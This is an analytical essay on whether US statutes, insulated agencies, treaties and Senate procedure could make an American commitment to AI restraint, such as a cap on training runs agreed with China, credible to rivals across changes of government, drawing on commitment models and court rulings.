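# Binding future US governments by statute and by insulated agencies, and whether either could make American AI restraint credible

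## How one US government can limit the next

A credible commitment is a promise that others can rely on because whoever holds power later would find it difficult or damaging to break. Making one is difficult whenever one side has to act before the other, as when a bank lends before the borrower repays, or a country gives up a weapon before it knows whether its neighbor will do the same. Elections add to the difficulty because a new American President inherits nearly all the powers of the last one, including the power to change policy.

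AI restraint, meaning any limit a government places on building, training, deploying or exporting advanced AI or the chips it needs, faces this problem. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on advanced AI, and the White House expected the first meeting by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said that the two sides would compare ways of testing models before release and open a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). Neither government would lose much if the other abandoned these arrangements, but it could lose far more if the other abandoned a mutual cap on training runs. Before agreeing to a cap, Beijing would have to judge whether Trump meant to keep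 it and whether the President who takes office in January 2029 would too, without knowing who that will be. An American AI company would have to make much the same judgment before relying on a federal limit to cancel a data center.

American law offers two broad ways to make a promise of AI restraint last. Congress can narrow what later Presidents may do, or it can give the decision to an agency that the President does not fully control. Both begin with a statute, though a promise can also take other forms.

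### The instruments, and who can undo them

For a rival, the forms differ mainly in how much trouble a later government must take to get out.

| Instrument | Who can undo it | By what steps | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement or political commitment | The President | An announcement; no legal step | At once |
| Executive order | Any sitting President; Congress too, if the order rests on power Congress delegated | A new order, or a statute | The day a new President takes office |
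| Agency rule | The agency; Congress; a court | Public notice, comments and a reasoned repeal, often followed by a lawsuit; or a statute | Usually months, often more than a year |
| Executive agreement | The President, if he made it on his own authority; disputed if Congress approved it | Notice to the other parties | The notice period in the text, if any |
| Statute | Congress and the President together, or two-thirds of both houses without him; a court, if the law is unconstitutional | A new law | Weeks if the parties agree, otherwise years or never |
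| Treaty | In practice the President alone, though no court has settled the point | Notice to the other parties | The notice period, often a year |
| Constitutional amendment | Two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states | A new amendment | Normally years; under ten months for the repeal of Prohibition in 1933 |

Executive orders are among the weaker ways to bind a later government. An order has the force of law if it rests on a power that the Constitution gives the President or that Congress has delegated, and it stays in force after the President who issued it leaves office. But a later President can normally revoke it immediately and without consulting the other branches, as Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service report. One of his examples is a 1992 order by George H. W. Bush that required federal contractors to post a notice that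 employees did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's revocation, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's order, each within a month of taking office.

To act this quickly, transition teams may draft orders before their candidate takes office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*, which quotes an aide to the younger Bush on an order that his successors would "have to repeal or live with." Congress seldom intervenes, and Richards cites one study in which it had modified fewer than 4% of executive orders. A President can revoke an order he dislikes and veto a bill that would repeal one he likes.

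Agency rules last longer than executive orders because the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires a federal agency to go through much the same steps to repeal a rule as to make one, and lets affected parties sue. The Supreme Court has held that courts cannot directly review the President's own actions under the act, but plaintiffs can still challenge what an agency does to carry out an executive order.

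Among US commitments to foreign governments, a treaty is in practice about as easy to leave as an executive agreement, although one might expect it to be the hardest to leave. In American usage, a treaty is an agreement that two-thirds of the Senate has approved (Mulligan 2023, *International Law and Agreements*). An executive agreement also binds the country but does not need that vote, and a non-binding instrument creates no legal duty. The Congressional Research Service (2018) noted that both the Obama and the first Trump administrations classed the Iran nuclear deal as non-binding.

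In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States out of the 1992 UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved without opposition. *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (Nevitt and Patel, 2026) reports that he did not consult the Senate. The convention requires a year's notice of withdrawal. Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* argues that a later President could rejoin 90 days after filing the papers, probably relying on the Senate's original vote. It also says that, in the mainstream legal view, a President may withdraw from a treaty unilaterally if international law permits the exit and neither the Senate nor Congress has set limits on it.

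No court has confirmed that view. The Supreme Court came closest in 1979, after Jimmy Carter gave notice that he was ending a defense treaty with Taiwan. Nine senators and 16 representatives sued. They won in the trial court and lost on appeal, and the Supreme Court then ordered the case dismissed without deciding who was right. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements*, four justices thought the dispute belonged to the elected branches. A fifth, Lewis Powell, thought it premature because the Senate had not passed a resolution against the exit. Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, draws the opposite conclusion from the lack of a ruling. In *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements*, he argues that Congress should take part in leaving agreements it helped to make, and he would extend its role even to the Paris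 climate agreement and the Iran deal. Nevitt and Patel call his theory compelling but untested.

Congress could challenge a President's power to leave a treaty by forbidding an exit in advance. Courts often follow Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in a 1952 case on the seizure of steel mills, in which he reasoned that a President's power is weakest when used against the expressed will of Congress. A law of December 2023 bars a President from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or a new statute. A rival should still not rely fully on such laws. When Congress imposed a waiting period on leaving the Open Skies Treaty, an agreement on surveillance flights, the Justice Department wrote that the requirement interfered with the President's exclusive authority.

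The US law that carries out an AI pact may matter more than the pact itself. The Congressional Research Service concluded that a President's withdrawal from an agreement does not repeal the law Congress passed to carry it out, unless Congress wrote that law to lapse with the agreement, as it did for several trade deals. Statutory limits on American labs would probably outlive the pact that prompted them.

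### Passing a law and repealing one

A bill becomes law when the House and the Senate pass the same text and the President signs it. Committees in each house usually work on it first, and most bills never leave committee. Both houses pass bills by simple majority, but the Senate must first end debate on most bills, which takes a vote of 60 of the 100 senators, called cloture. Forty-one senators can therefore block a bill that the majority supports, which is called a filibuster. Mesa (2026) points out in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle* that they do not have to keep talking, because a senator today can simply object. If the President vetoes the bill, it becomes law only if two-thirds of each house vote to override the veto, which means 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes.

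A statute is durable because repealing it requires the same process as passing it. A later Congress can repeal an AI law, but only if it finds the votes. Scholars call this kind of durability de facto entrenchment.

Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January 2027, their largest majority since 2009, according to *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster?* (Greene, 2026). They would still need four Republican senators to bring an AI law to a vote, and eleven to override Trump, who keeps his veto until January 2029. If the law passed and the next President wanted to repeal it, that President would need a majority in the House and, under present rules, 60 senators. These requirements would help protect the law in 2029, but they are also a good reason to doubt that it will pass by then.

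The Senate's 60-vote threshold is weaker than it looks because it comes from the Senate's own rules, which a simple majority can override. Senators did so for most nominees in 2013 and for Supreme Court nominees in 2017, but they have kept the threshold for legislation. A Democratic attempt to weaken the filibuster for voting rights bills failed in January 2022 when two Democrats sided with the Republicans, and in 2026 the Republican leader, John Thune, repeatedly told Trump that he lacked the votes to end it. KIOS's *Under pressure from President Trump, can the filibuster survive 2026?* (2026) attributes this restraint to majority senators' expectation that they will be in the minority again one day. The restraint is real, but it depends on how senators judge their own interests, which a foreign government cannot control.

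Under a procedure called budget reconciliation, the Senate can pass tax and spending bills with 51 votes, within strict limits, so a narrow majority may be able to cut an agency's funds even when it lacks the votes to repeal the agency's powers. Ordinary annual spending bills need 60 votes, so a minority can also block funding for an agency that depends on them. In February 2026 the Department of Homeland Security shut down because Senate Democrats would not advance money for immigration enforcement without reforms, and it was still shut down in mid-April.

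### Limiting discretion and moving the decision

A law also needs somebody to carry it out. An executive department answers to a single secretary, whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent and can dismiss for any reason. The Department of Commerce, which administers export controls on AI chips, is one such department. A commission has several members, commonly five, who decide by majority vote. They serve fixed terms that end in different years, and Congress often caps the number who may come from one party. For many commissions, Congress has also added for-cause removal protection, a rule that the President may dismiss a member only for stated reasons such as neglect of duty.

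A new Secretary of Commerce can be at work within weeks, but a President who waits for vacancies on a five-member commission needs much longer to appoint a majority. If one member's term ends each summer, the President fills a third seat in the third summer in office. Whether a President still has to wait depends on the Supreme Court's 2026 rulings on removal.

Statutory lock-in is the use of an ordinary law to limit what later Presidents may do. The President still makes the decision but has fewer lawful choices. For example, Obama imposed sanctions on Russia through a series of executive orders, and Congress then wrote the terms of those orders into a statute. According to Richards, a President can no longer lift the sanctions just by issuing a new order, and must follow the statutory procedure and meet its conditions.

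An insulated agency is a government body whose leaders, money or procedures are partly shielded from the President's control. With such an agency, Congress fixes who decides the policy but may leave its content quite open.

Congress could use either method to cap the size of training runs. With lock-in, it would write the cap into law and perhaps let the President raise it after certifying that certain safety tests exist. With an insulated agency, it would create a commission, tell it which harms to prevent, and let it set and adjust the cap. A President who disliked the statutory cap would try to interpret the certification requirement loosely or would neglect to enforce the cap. A President who disliked the commission's cap would target the commissioners or their budget. A rival would therefore need to watch for different things in each case, though Congress could end either arrangement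 by repealing the law.

Neither statutes nor insulated agencies can cover every subject. Congress cannot legislate on a power that the Constitution gives to the President alone, as the Supreme Court held in 2015 when it struck down a law on how passports should describe Jerusalem. Limits on what private companies may build look safe from that objection because Congress regulates commerce, but a law dictating what the President says to Beijing would be open to it.

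### Credibility and flexibility

An American promise is credible to the extent that outsiders can count on it to survive a change of government, and flexible to the extent that the government can change the policy when the facts change, without too much difficulty or delay. Increasing one usually reduces the other because the same hurdle applies to every change, whatever the reason for it. A 60-vote threshold that stops a President from scrapping a training cap as a favor to a donor also stops a President from fixing a cap that new training methods have made pointless. For AI, the loss of flexibility is likely to be serious because legislators have to specify a measurable quantity, and engineers may soon find a way to make it irrelevant.

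A gain in flexibility does not always bring an equal loss of credibility. A commission can revise its rules without a new statute, which recovers some flexibility, but the rival must then trust the commission. Congress can also set conditions under which a limit automatically loosens or tightens, but these help only with events that somebody foresaw. A government can also lose credibility and gain little useful flexibility. Nevitt and Patel make roughly this complaint about American climate policy. The country has joined and left agreements several times in just over a decade, and they conclude that neither allies nor adversaries can rely on it. The reversals are documented, but it is harder to establish how far they have changed what other governments do, and Nevitt and Patel do not measure this.

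Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions, and none settles much alone. A formal model can show when binding its successor benefits a government, given assumptions about what each side wants and knows, but it cannot show that real governments fit those assumptions. Court rulings establish what the law allows for now. Case histories best show how officials got around a restriction, though the famous cases may not be typical. Statistical studies cover many laws or agencies at once, but Congress may protect exactly the policies that would have lasted anyway. Survey experiments measure how people react to a broken promise in an invented story. The AI bills now before Congress show what some members are prepared to propose, but they are weak evidence of what Congress will pass.

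## What formal models say about commitment and its price

Even a well-meaning government that never loses an election can break a good promise, because the policy that was best to announce may no longer be the best to carry out once people have acted on the announcement. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott gave the standard account in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), which helped win them the 2004 Nobel prize in economics.

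One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody should build. The government can announce that it will never pay for dams there, and if builders believed this, they would stay away. But once houses stand on the plain, protecting them is the better choice. Builders know this, so they build, and the Army Corps of Engineers then puts up dams and levees. Patents pose a similar problem. A government wants inventors to expect a monopoly, but once the invention exists, society gains most if anyone may copy it.

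The general argument needs only two periods. People choose an action, x₁, in the first, and the government sets a policy, π₂, in the second. Because people look ahead, x₁ depends on what they expect π₂ to be. A government that plans at the outset considers both what π₂ will do in the second period and how expectations of it will change x₁. A government that decides in the second period ignores the effect on x₁, which is already settled. The two decisions agree only if the expected policy does not change early behavior (∂x₁/∂π₂ = 0), or if the change does not affect welfare. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, notes that this result was surprising because the problem appears even in a society of identical households.

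A deal on training runs is open to time inconsistency if the first move is hard to reverse. Suppose China dismantles some of its data centers because it expects American labs to stay under a cap. Washington might then do better by lifting the cap and taking the lead, and Beijing can foresee this before it dismantles anything. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, points out that even a benevolent dictator would face time inconsistency, and that policy swings between parties with different goals are a separate, political problem.

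Kydland and Prescott proposed rules simple enough that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and institutions that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. Congress could, for example, legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years. Two years is a long delay for a rule about AI, so the arrangement would depend heavily on who can declare an emergency.

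### Delegation and the cost of an override

Economists worked out the theory of delegation for central banks. A government is tempted to create more inflation than people expect because the surprise raises employment for a while. Workers and firms anticipate this and build it into wages, which leaves the country with higher inflation and no extra jobs. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that society can gain by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does. But this banker does too little for employment when a large supply shock hits, so the ideal appointee places a large but finite weight on inflation.

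An AI commission could work the same way. Commissioners who worry about accidents more than most voters do would keep a training cap in place when a President wanted it gone, but they would also be slow to relax it when the evidence changed.

In *Risks to Central-Bank Independence* (2021), Rogoff recalls that referees disliked his solution, an independent central bank, because the government could take away that independence whenever it liked. He thought the friction of doing so might be enough.

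Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model gives that friction a price. The government appoints a Rogoff-style official but can override her at a fixed cost, c. A simplified version shows the logic. Let z be the size of a shock, with zero meaning normal times. The government would like to respond by g × z and the official by b × z, where b is smaller than g. If the government's loss is the square of the gap between the actual policy and the one it wants, an override is worth its cost only when

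(g − b)² z² > c, which is the same as |z| > √c / (g − b).

The government overrides the official only if the shock is large enough to justify the loss from doing so. The official anticipates this, so she follows her own preference below that threshold and concedes just enough above it to keep an override from being worthwhile. Lohmann describes the outcome as a central bank that gives in "not all the time, and not all the way, but some." With g = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 1, the threshold is a shock of 2. At a shock of 3, the government wants a response of 3, the official would prefer 1.5, and she settles on 2.

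In equilibrium, the government never overrides anyone. A rival that studies an American agency should therefore not take the absence of firings and overruled decisions as proof of independence, because the agency may have given way early.

Eijffinger and Schaling (1995), in *Optimal commitment in an open economy*, found that central banks should be more independent when productivity shocks vary less. If the result carries over to AI, it favors a looser commitment there than in monetary policy, because the facts about AI change faster.

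Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, doubt that governments can use Lohmann's design as written. It assumes that a government can choose both the official's preferences and exactly how much it loses by overriding the official. The public must also believe that the government will intervene in extraordinary times but not in ordinary ones. British law, for example, lets the Treasury instruct the Bank of England in "extreme economic circumstances," but people are unlikely to agree on what those are.

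Their alternative resembles an American commission. Two members serve overlapping terms, and the public cannot tell whether a new member is a hawk, who always votes for zero inflation, or a dove, who would like to raise output. A new dove has reason to vote like a hawk to build a reputation as one, unless a shock is so large that responding to it is worth more than the reputation. The committee is therefore strict in normal times and flexible in a crisis, and nobody has to override it. Under a wide range of assumptions, it does better than either a fixed rule or a single dove with full discretion. But it works only if the government leaves the members alone until their terms end.

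The availability of an exit can also weaken a commitment. Obstfeld's *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (1991) models a government that has fixed its exchange rate and faces a political penalty if it devalues. Its gain from devaluing grows with the square of φ + k + u, where φ is the devaluation that markets expect, k is a lasting shortfall in employment and u is the latest shock. When φ rises, a smaller shock is enough to make the government devalue. Expecting an exit thus makes one more likely, and the same penalty can support either a good outcome or one far worse than a permanently fixed rate. In an AI deal, Beijing might keep spare chip clusters ready because it expected Washington to leave, which would give Washington a reason to do so.

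Lohmann's later work traces the cost c to audiences, groups that notice a broken commitment and can punish whoever broke it. Voters can punish severely, but they follow few details and cannot easily tell a justified exception from a betrayal. Specialists can tell the difference but have fewer votes. Germany's central bank regularly missed its announced money-supply targets but kept its reputation because it explained each miss to experts who understood the reasons.

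A cap on training compute would probably have a specialist audience of this kind, which helps flexibility more than credibility. Lohmann also argues that audiences with enough interest, information and power are hard to find in international affairs, which she uses to explain why borrowers so often break the conditions on International Monetary Fund loans. If the United States broke a promise to China, most of the punishment would have to come from inside the United States.

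Governments are also less willing to make a promise that would be very damaging to break. *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) identifies this as a key reason why policymakers avoid strong exchange-rate commitments.

### Why laws last, including bad ones

Political scientists explain why statutes last by counting the people who must agree to change them. Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) lines up legislators by the policy each prefers. Applied to a training cap, his model would rank the senators from 1, who wants the tightest cap, to 100, who wants the loosest. Under a President who wants looser limits, a bill to loosen the cap needs senator 41's vote to reach 60, and a bill to tighten it needs senator 67's vote to survive a veto. If the existing cap lies between what those two senators prefer, a range Krehbiel calls the gridlock interval,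 neither bill can become law.

Under a President who wants tighter limits, the interval runs from senator 34 to senator 60. A cap that suits senator 37 is therefore safe under that President, but it can be loosened under a successor who wants looser limits, even if no Senate seat has changed hands. A cap that suits senator 50 is safe under both. A party that uses a rare large majority to pass the strictest cap it can get may be giving up durability.

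A law inside the gridlock interval keeps its wording, but its effect can change. A cap on computing power becomes looser every year, without a vote, as training methods improve. If the President prefers a loose cap, Congress cannot tighten it until even senator 67 finds it too weak. Rogoff gives the example of Milton Friedman, who wanted the US Constitution to require a fixed rate of money growth and did not foresee that new payment systems would make the demand for money extremely unstable.

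George Tsebelis extended the reasoning to other political systems in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is any person or body that must agree before a policy can change. Policy becomes more stable as the number of veto players grows and as their preferences move further apart, whether or not the policy still works. But a new veto player whose preferences fall between those of the existing ones adds no stability, because the existing ones would already block any change it would block.

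Veto players may also only delay a change and make it politically damaging for the government that wants it. German regional governments appointed most of the central bank's council and controlled the upper house, which had to consent to any change in the bank's legal independence. According to Lohmann, the national government still got roughly the reforms it wanted in 1957 and 1992, though it faced delays and suffered politically.

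### Why parties insulate their policies

Insulating an agency also limits the party that creates it. Terry Moe explained in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) why a party might accept this. The party in power knows that its opponents will one day inherit whatever powers it creates, so it may write detailed mandates, deadlines and procedures into the law. These make the agency harder for either party to redirect.

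Opponents often have enough votes to demand concessions, and they may use that power to make the agency weak. Moe's argument implies that an elaborate structure is an ambiguous sign to a rival, because it could either protect AI limits from a hostile President or be a concession that opponents demanded for letting the bill pass.

Rui de Figueiredo qualified the theory in a 2002 article, *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty, and Policy Insulation*. In his model, two groups alternate in power, and insulation protects a policy but makes it less efficient. If both groups expect to govern often, they may do better if neither insulates its policies. A group that rarely wins has the most reason to insulate, because it has little time in office to set policy. In the United States, such a group would also have the most trouble getting the 60 Senate votes usually needed to pass legislation.

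### A rival's decision, worked through

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. A rival gains 3 if both countries restrain their AI development, loses 5 if it restrains alone and gets 0 if it races. If p is the chance that the United States keeps its word, the rival's expected payoff from restraint is 3p − 5(1 − p). Restraint is therefore at least as good for the rival as racing only when p is 0.625 or more.

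Suppose each presidential election has a 50% chance of changing the president's party. If a new party revokes an executive order 80% of the time, the order has a 60% chance of surviving each election (1 − 0.5 × 0.8). If the new party can undo a statute only 10% of the time, the statute has a 95% chance of surviving.

| | After one election | After two elections |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order: chance it survives | 0.60 | 0.36 |
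| Rival's expected result from restraint | −0.20 | −2.12 |
| Statute: chance it survives | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Rival's expected result from restraint | 2.60 | 2.22 |

The rival restrains if the United States offers a statute but races if it offers an order. Over one election, the order fails only narrowly. If a new party revoked it 70% of the time, the order would survive with a probability of 0.65, which would be enough for the rival to restrain, and a statute would add unnecessary rigidity. Over two elections, the rival would restrain under an order only if the chance of a new party revoking it dropped to about 42%.

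Suppose mutual restraint is also worth 3 to the United States if it is sound policy, but there is a chance m it proves mistaken, perhaps because the cap blocks research that would have made AI safer. Being stuck with a mistaken cap is worth −5 to the United States. Ignoring the small chance of repeal, the statute is worth 3(1 − m) − 5m. An executive order is worth 0, since the rival races. The statute is therefore worse than the order once m exceeds 0.375. If being stuck were worth −10, that threshold would fall to about 0.23.

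A good exit changes this considerably. Suppose the law releases the United States from four out of five mistaken caps, with enough notice that the rival can resume work too and both payoffs return to 0. The lock is then worth having as long as m is below 0.75. But a President might use the exit on a pretext and skip the notice, leaving the rival to restrain alone. Over one election, the rival would still restrain if the chance of such abuse were one in three. Over two elections, it would restrain only if the chance after each were no more than about one in six.

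### What the models leave out

These calculations assume that the restraint holds as long as the law is on the books, but a President who cannot repeal a cap may decline to enforce it. Suppose a new party that fails to undo the statute stops enforcing it 40% of the time. The chance that the restraint survives one election falls from 0.95 to 0.77, and the chance that it survives two is 0.59. The rival then races, even though the statute is almost as likely to stay on the books as before.

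The models also do not allow for a court that changes the rules. The Supreme Court can end a form of protection for many agencies at once, in a case that has nothing to do with AI. If a rival relied on two separate commissions, expecting one to survive if the other fell, a single ruling could still end the protection of both.

In Lohmann's model, the government and the official also agree on how large the shock is. In an AI deal, the two countries could disagree about whether a new model is dangerous, whether a lab has exceeded the cap or whether the other side cheated first. A President who wanted to leave would have reason to favor whichever reading of the evidence allowed it. Congress could limit this by tying exit from the deal to a published test result, although labs and officials could still argue over the test.

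## Court rulings and Senate rules on binding a later Congress

Congress could try to protect an AI cap by writing into the law that nobody may repeal it before 2036, or that repeal requires a three-fifths vote in each house. Such a clause would be legislative entrenchment, an attempt by one Congress to stop a later one from repealing its law by ordinary means. American judges have rejected the idea for two centuries, mostly in cases about other issues.

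*Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), the case usually cited for the rule that a legislature cannot bind its successors, went against the legislature that tried to repeal. In 1795 Georgia's legislature sold a huge tract of western land to speculators who had bribed many of its members. Voters removed several of those members, and the new legislature declared the sales void and ordered the original law burned in public, as the Federal Judicial Center recounts. John Peck, a Massachusetts speculator, later bought some of the land and sold it to Robert Fletcher, who sued him over the doubtful title. In the Supreme Court, Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that "one legislature cannot abridge the powers of a succeeding legislature." But he distinguished laws, which a later legislature may undo, from contracts, as the Constitutional Law Reporter (2015) explains. Georgia had made a contract, and the Constitution's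 ban on impairing contracts applies to states but not to Congress.

The dispute in *Newton v. Commissioners* (1879) began when Ohio agreed to put a county seat "permanently" in the town of Canfield if the residents supplied land and $5,000 for buildings. The residents did so, but the legislature later moved the seat to Youngstown. The Supreme Court upheld the move because each legislature has the same power over public matters as the one before it. A lab that spent money relying on a federal AI cap would be in much the same position as the residents of Canfield.

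The Supreme Court considered a milder kind of entrenchment in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012). Under an 1871 law, a reduction in criminal penalties does not apply to crimes already committed unless Congress "expressly" provides that it does. In 2010 Congress reduced the penalties for crack cocaine without mentioning people who had already committed offenses but had not yet been sentenced. The Court ruled five to four that they should receive the lighter penalties. Justice Stephen Breyer reasoned that the 1871 Congress could not dictate the words later ones must use, so it was enough that the 2010 law fairly implied that the lighter penalties applied to these people. The dissenters disagreed about the outcome but accepted that such requirements do not bind later Congresses.

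Congress could still write into an AI cap that a later law can loosen it only by mentioning it explicitly. A judge might then find that a vague line in a long spending bill had left the cap alone, but the clause would not stop Congress from deliberately repealing the cap.

### Breaking a contract and paying for it

Contracts offer a partial way around the rule. During the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones whose debts exceeded their assets. In return, regulators let the buyers count that gap, recorded as goodwill, toward the capital they had to hold. Congress ended this treatment in 1989. Regulators seized two of the three banks whose claims reached the Supreme Court, and the third survived by raising new private capital.

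In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Court held by seven votes to two that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages. Justice David Souter's lead opinion reconciled this with the rule against entrenchment by reading the contracts as promises to cover the banks' losses if the rules changed, rather than promises to leave the rules alone. Congress therefore remained free to change the rules.

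Damages resemble the fixed cost of an override in Lohmann's model, except that taxpayers pay them, often much later. Glendale Federal, the bank that survived, first won about $909 million. An appeals court threw out that award, then upheld a later one of about $381 million in 2004, 15 years after Congress changed the law.

The government could likewise promise to compensate a lab that cancels a data center because of a cap, should Congress later lift the cap. The contract would have to state clearly that the government bears this risk, since courts are reluctant to infer such promises. The contract would give Beijing less assurance. Federal law generally keeps claims that depend on a treaty out of the Court of Federal Claims, which hears most large contract suits against the government. The labs holding these contracts might also lobby to lift the cap, and they could waive their claims to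 get it lifted.

### The dispute over the rule

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued in *Legislative Entrenchment: A Reappraisal* (2002) that the rule has no sound basis. The Constitution does not state it. Entrenchment takes a power away from a later legislature only if that legislature had the power to repeal entrenched laws in the first place, which Marshall's sentence assumes without proving. Congress already binds its successors in other ways, for instance by borrowing money that they must repay. Posner and Vermeule considered an entrenched statute no more objectionable than these commitments, and potentially just as useful.

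Julian Eule defended the rule against binding later legislatures in *Temporal Limits on the Legislative Mandate* (1987). He treated legislators as agents whom voters appoint for a limited time, so they cannot commit voters beyond that time. But ordinary statutes also outlast the legislators who pass them, and a later majority may be unable to repeal them over a veto. Eule therefore has to explain why a deliberate bar on repeal is worse than an incidental one.

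A better reason is the Constitution's procedure for making laws. John Roberts (a law professor, not the Chief Justice) and Erwin Chemerinsky relied on it in their 2003 reply to Posner and Vermeule. Stewart Sterk defended the rule the same year in *Retrenchment on Entrenchment*. The Constitution lists the actions that require more than a majority, such as overriding a veto, and repealing a statute is not among them. If Congress could add to the list, 51 senators could pass a law that 59 of their successors could not repeal, even if the House and the President agreed with the repeal.

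Posner and Vermeule can answer that each house sets its own procedures and could refuse to consider a repeal, but a house can also change those procedures. If it did so and the repeal became law, a court could enforce the entrenchment clause only by ignoring a statute that both houses had passed and the President had signed. Posner and Vermeule show that the rule is less self-evident than Marshall made it sound, but they have no convincing answer to this enforcement problem. No federal court has enforced such a clause against a later Congress, so a rival would be unwise to count on a court to do so.

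### The Independent Payment Advisory Board

Congress came close to legislative entrenchment in the 2010 Affordable Care Act. The act created the Independent Payment Advisory Board, a 15-member body that would propose savings whenever spending on Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, grew faster than a target. The Secretary of Health and Human Services had to carry out the board's proposals unless Congress found equivalent savings.

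Doctors, hospitals and drug companies had obvious reasons to want the board gone, but the act gave Congress only a narrow way to abolish it. A member had to introduce a joint resolution with prescribed wording by February 1, 2017. Three-fifths of all members of each house had to vote for it, and it had to become law by August 15. Read literally, the act made the board permanent if Congress missed that date. Opponents sued, but a federal appeals court dismissed their challenge in 2014 as premature because the board had not yet done anything.

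Members of both parties introduced the resolution on time, but Congress did not pass it. In February 2018 Congress abolished the board anyway, in a short provision of a large budget bill. The bill passed the Senate by 71 votes to 28 and the House by 240 to 186. The House vote was about 20 short of the three-fifths that the 2010 act required, but the repeal still took effect. No President had ever nominated anyone to the board, so it had never had any members, and Medicare spending had grown too slowly to trigger its powers.

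The board was easy to repeal because it had opponents in both parties and few defenders. The same act's expansion of health insurance had no special protection against repeal, yet it survived in 2017, when Republicans held the presidency and both houses. They used budget reconciliation, so they needed only a simple majority in the Senate, but the last attempt failed there in July by 49 votes to 51. By then about 20 million people had gained insurance, and hospitals and many governors wanted them to keep it. Within a year of that vote, Congress repealed the board it had tried to entrench.

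The repeal window was also inflexible. In 2010 the drafters chose the one year in which Congress could reconsider, without knowing whether the board would have made any decisions by then. A similar window in an AI law could close before anyone knew which training methods mattered.

### Defenders and committees

Daryl Levinson and Benjamin Sachs give a general account of such differences in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (2015). A party can entrench a policy formally, by changing the legal rules for repeal, or it can strengthen the groups that will defend the policy or weaken those that will attack it. Franklin Roosevelt had the second approach in mind when he insisted that workers pay into Social Security, the public pension program. He thought contributors would feel entitled to their pensions and that no later politician could take them away.

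An AI cap would begin with few organized defenders because the public it protects may never learn which accident it prevented, while the companies it restricts know what they are losing. Congress could create some defenders by requiring outside safety tests, which would give testing firms a business to protect, or by issuing licenses, which established labs would want newcomers to need too. Those groups might then fight any change that hurt them, even one supported by the evidence.

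Committees also protect existing laws, because a chair can decline to hold a hearing on a repeal bill. But the majority party controls the chairs, so this mainly stops repeals that its leaders oppose. Leaders who want a repeal can attach it to a bill that Congress can hardly refuse to pass, as they did to repeal the payment board.

### How simple majorities have cut back the filibuster

The filibuster gives a Senate minority more power to block change. The Senate created cloture, the vote to end debate, in 1917 (Roll Call, *'Save the Senate'?*, 2026) and lowered the threshold from 67 votes to 60 in 1975 (The Korea Times, *Bring back the full Senate filibuster to help America*, 2026). Senators can also filibuster a formal change to the rules, and ending that filibuster takes 67 votes. Since 2013, majorities have avoided this requirement by voting to reinterpret the existing rules.

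The Congressional Research Service's *Consideration of Nominations En Bloc* (2025) describes how Senate Republicans made a simple majority enough to end debate on batches of the President's nominees in September 2025. They began with a list of 48, but a cloture vote on it failed with 52 votes in favor. John Thune, the majority leader, moved to reconsider, a motion that Senate rules do not allow senators to debate. He then claimed that a simple majority was enough for cloture. The presiding officer ruled against him, and Thune appealed to the full Senate. Democrats could not filibuster the appeal because it concerned a vote that was itself closed to debate. Senators overturned the ruling by 53 votes to 45 and then ended debate on the list by 53 to 43, all on the same day and without changing the written rule.

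The batch procedure excludes judges and 21 senior posts, including the chair of the Federal Reserve, but it appears to cover members of most regulatory commissions. A President with a Senate majority could therefore fill several seats on an AI commission at once, but only if they were vacant.

In May 2025 the majority also widened an exception that covers legislation. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress overturn a recent agency rule with a joint resolution that senators cannot filibuster. The Environmental Protection Agency had sent Congress three decisions that let California set its own vehicle emission standards, and it labeled them rules. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, indicated that they were not rules. The Senate's parliamentarian, its neutral adviser on procedure, agreed that the Act's filibuster-proof process did not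 apply. The Senate then decided, in two votes of 51 to 46, that it could accept an agency's own description of its action as a rule (Reynolds, *The Senate's Recent Actions on the Congressional Review Act*).

Thune insisted that this had "nothing to do with the legislative filibuster," according to Axios' *Senate nixes California car-emission rules after procedural spat* (2025). Democrats disagreed. Before the votes, the *Padilla CRA Parl Memo*, which argued California senator Alex Padilla's case, counted six occasions in 30 years when the Senate had reversed its presiding officer. None had let a simple majority pass a bill that would otherwise have needed 60 votes. The memo is partisan, but it identifies a real difference between confirming officials and changing policy.

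An objection in the Congressional Record (2025) bears more directly on entrenchment. At this stage of the process, the 1996 act waived all points of order, which are claims that the Senate is breaking its rules. Thune's plan depended on raising one, so opponents accused Republicans of creating a Senate exception to a procedure that both houses and a President had enacted. Reynolds finds the act at least plausibly unclear on this question, but 51 senators settled it by themselves, and 51 senators could do the same with a special repeal procedure in an AI law.

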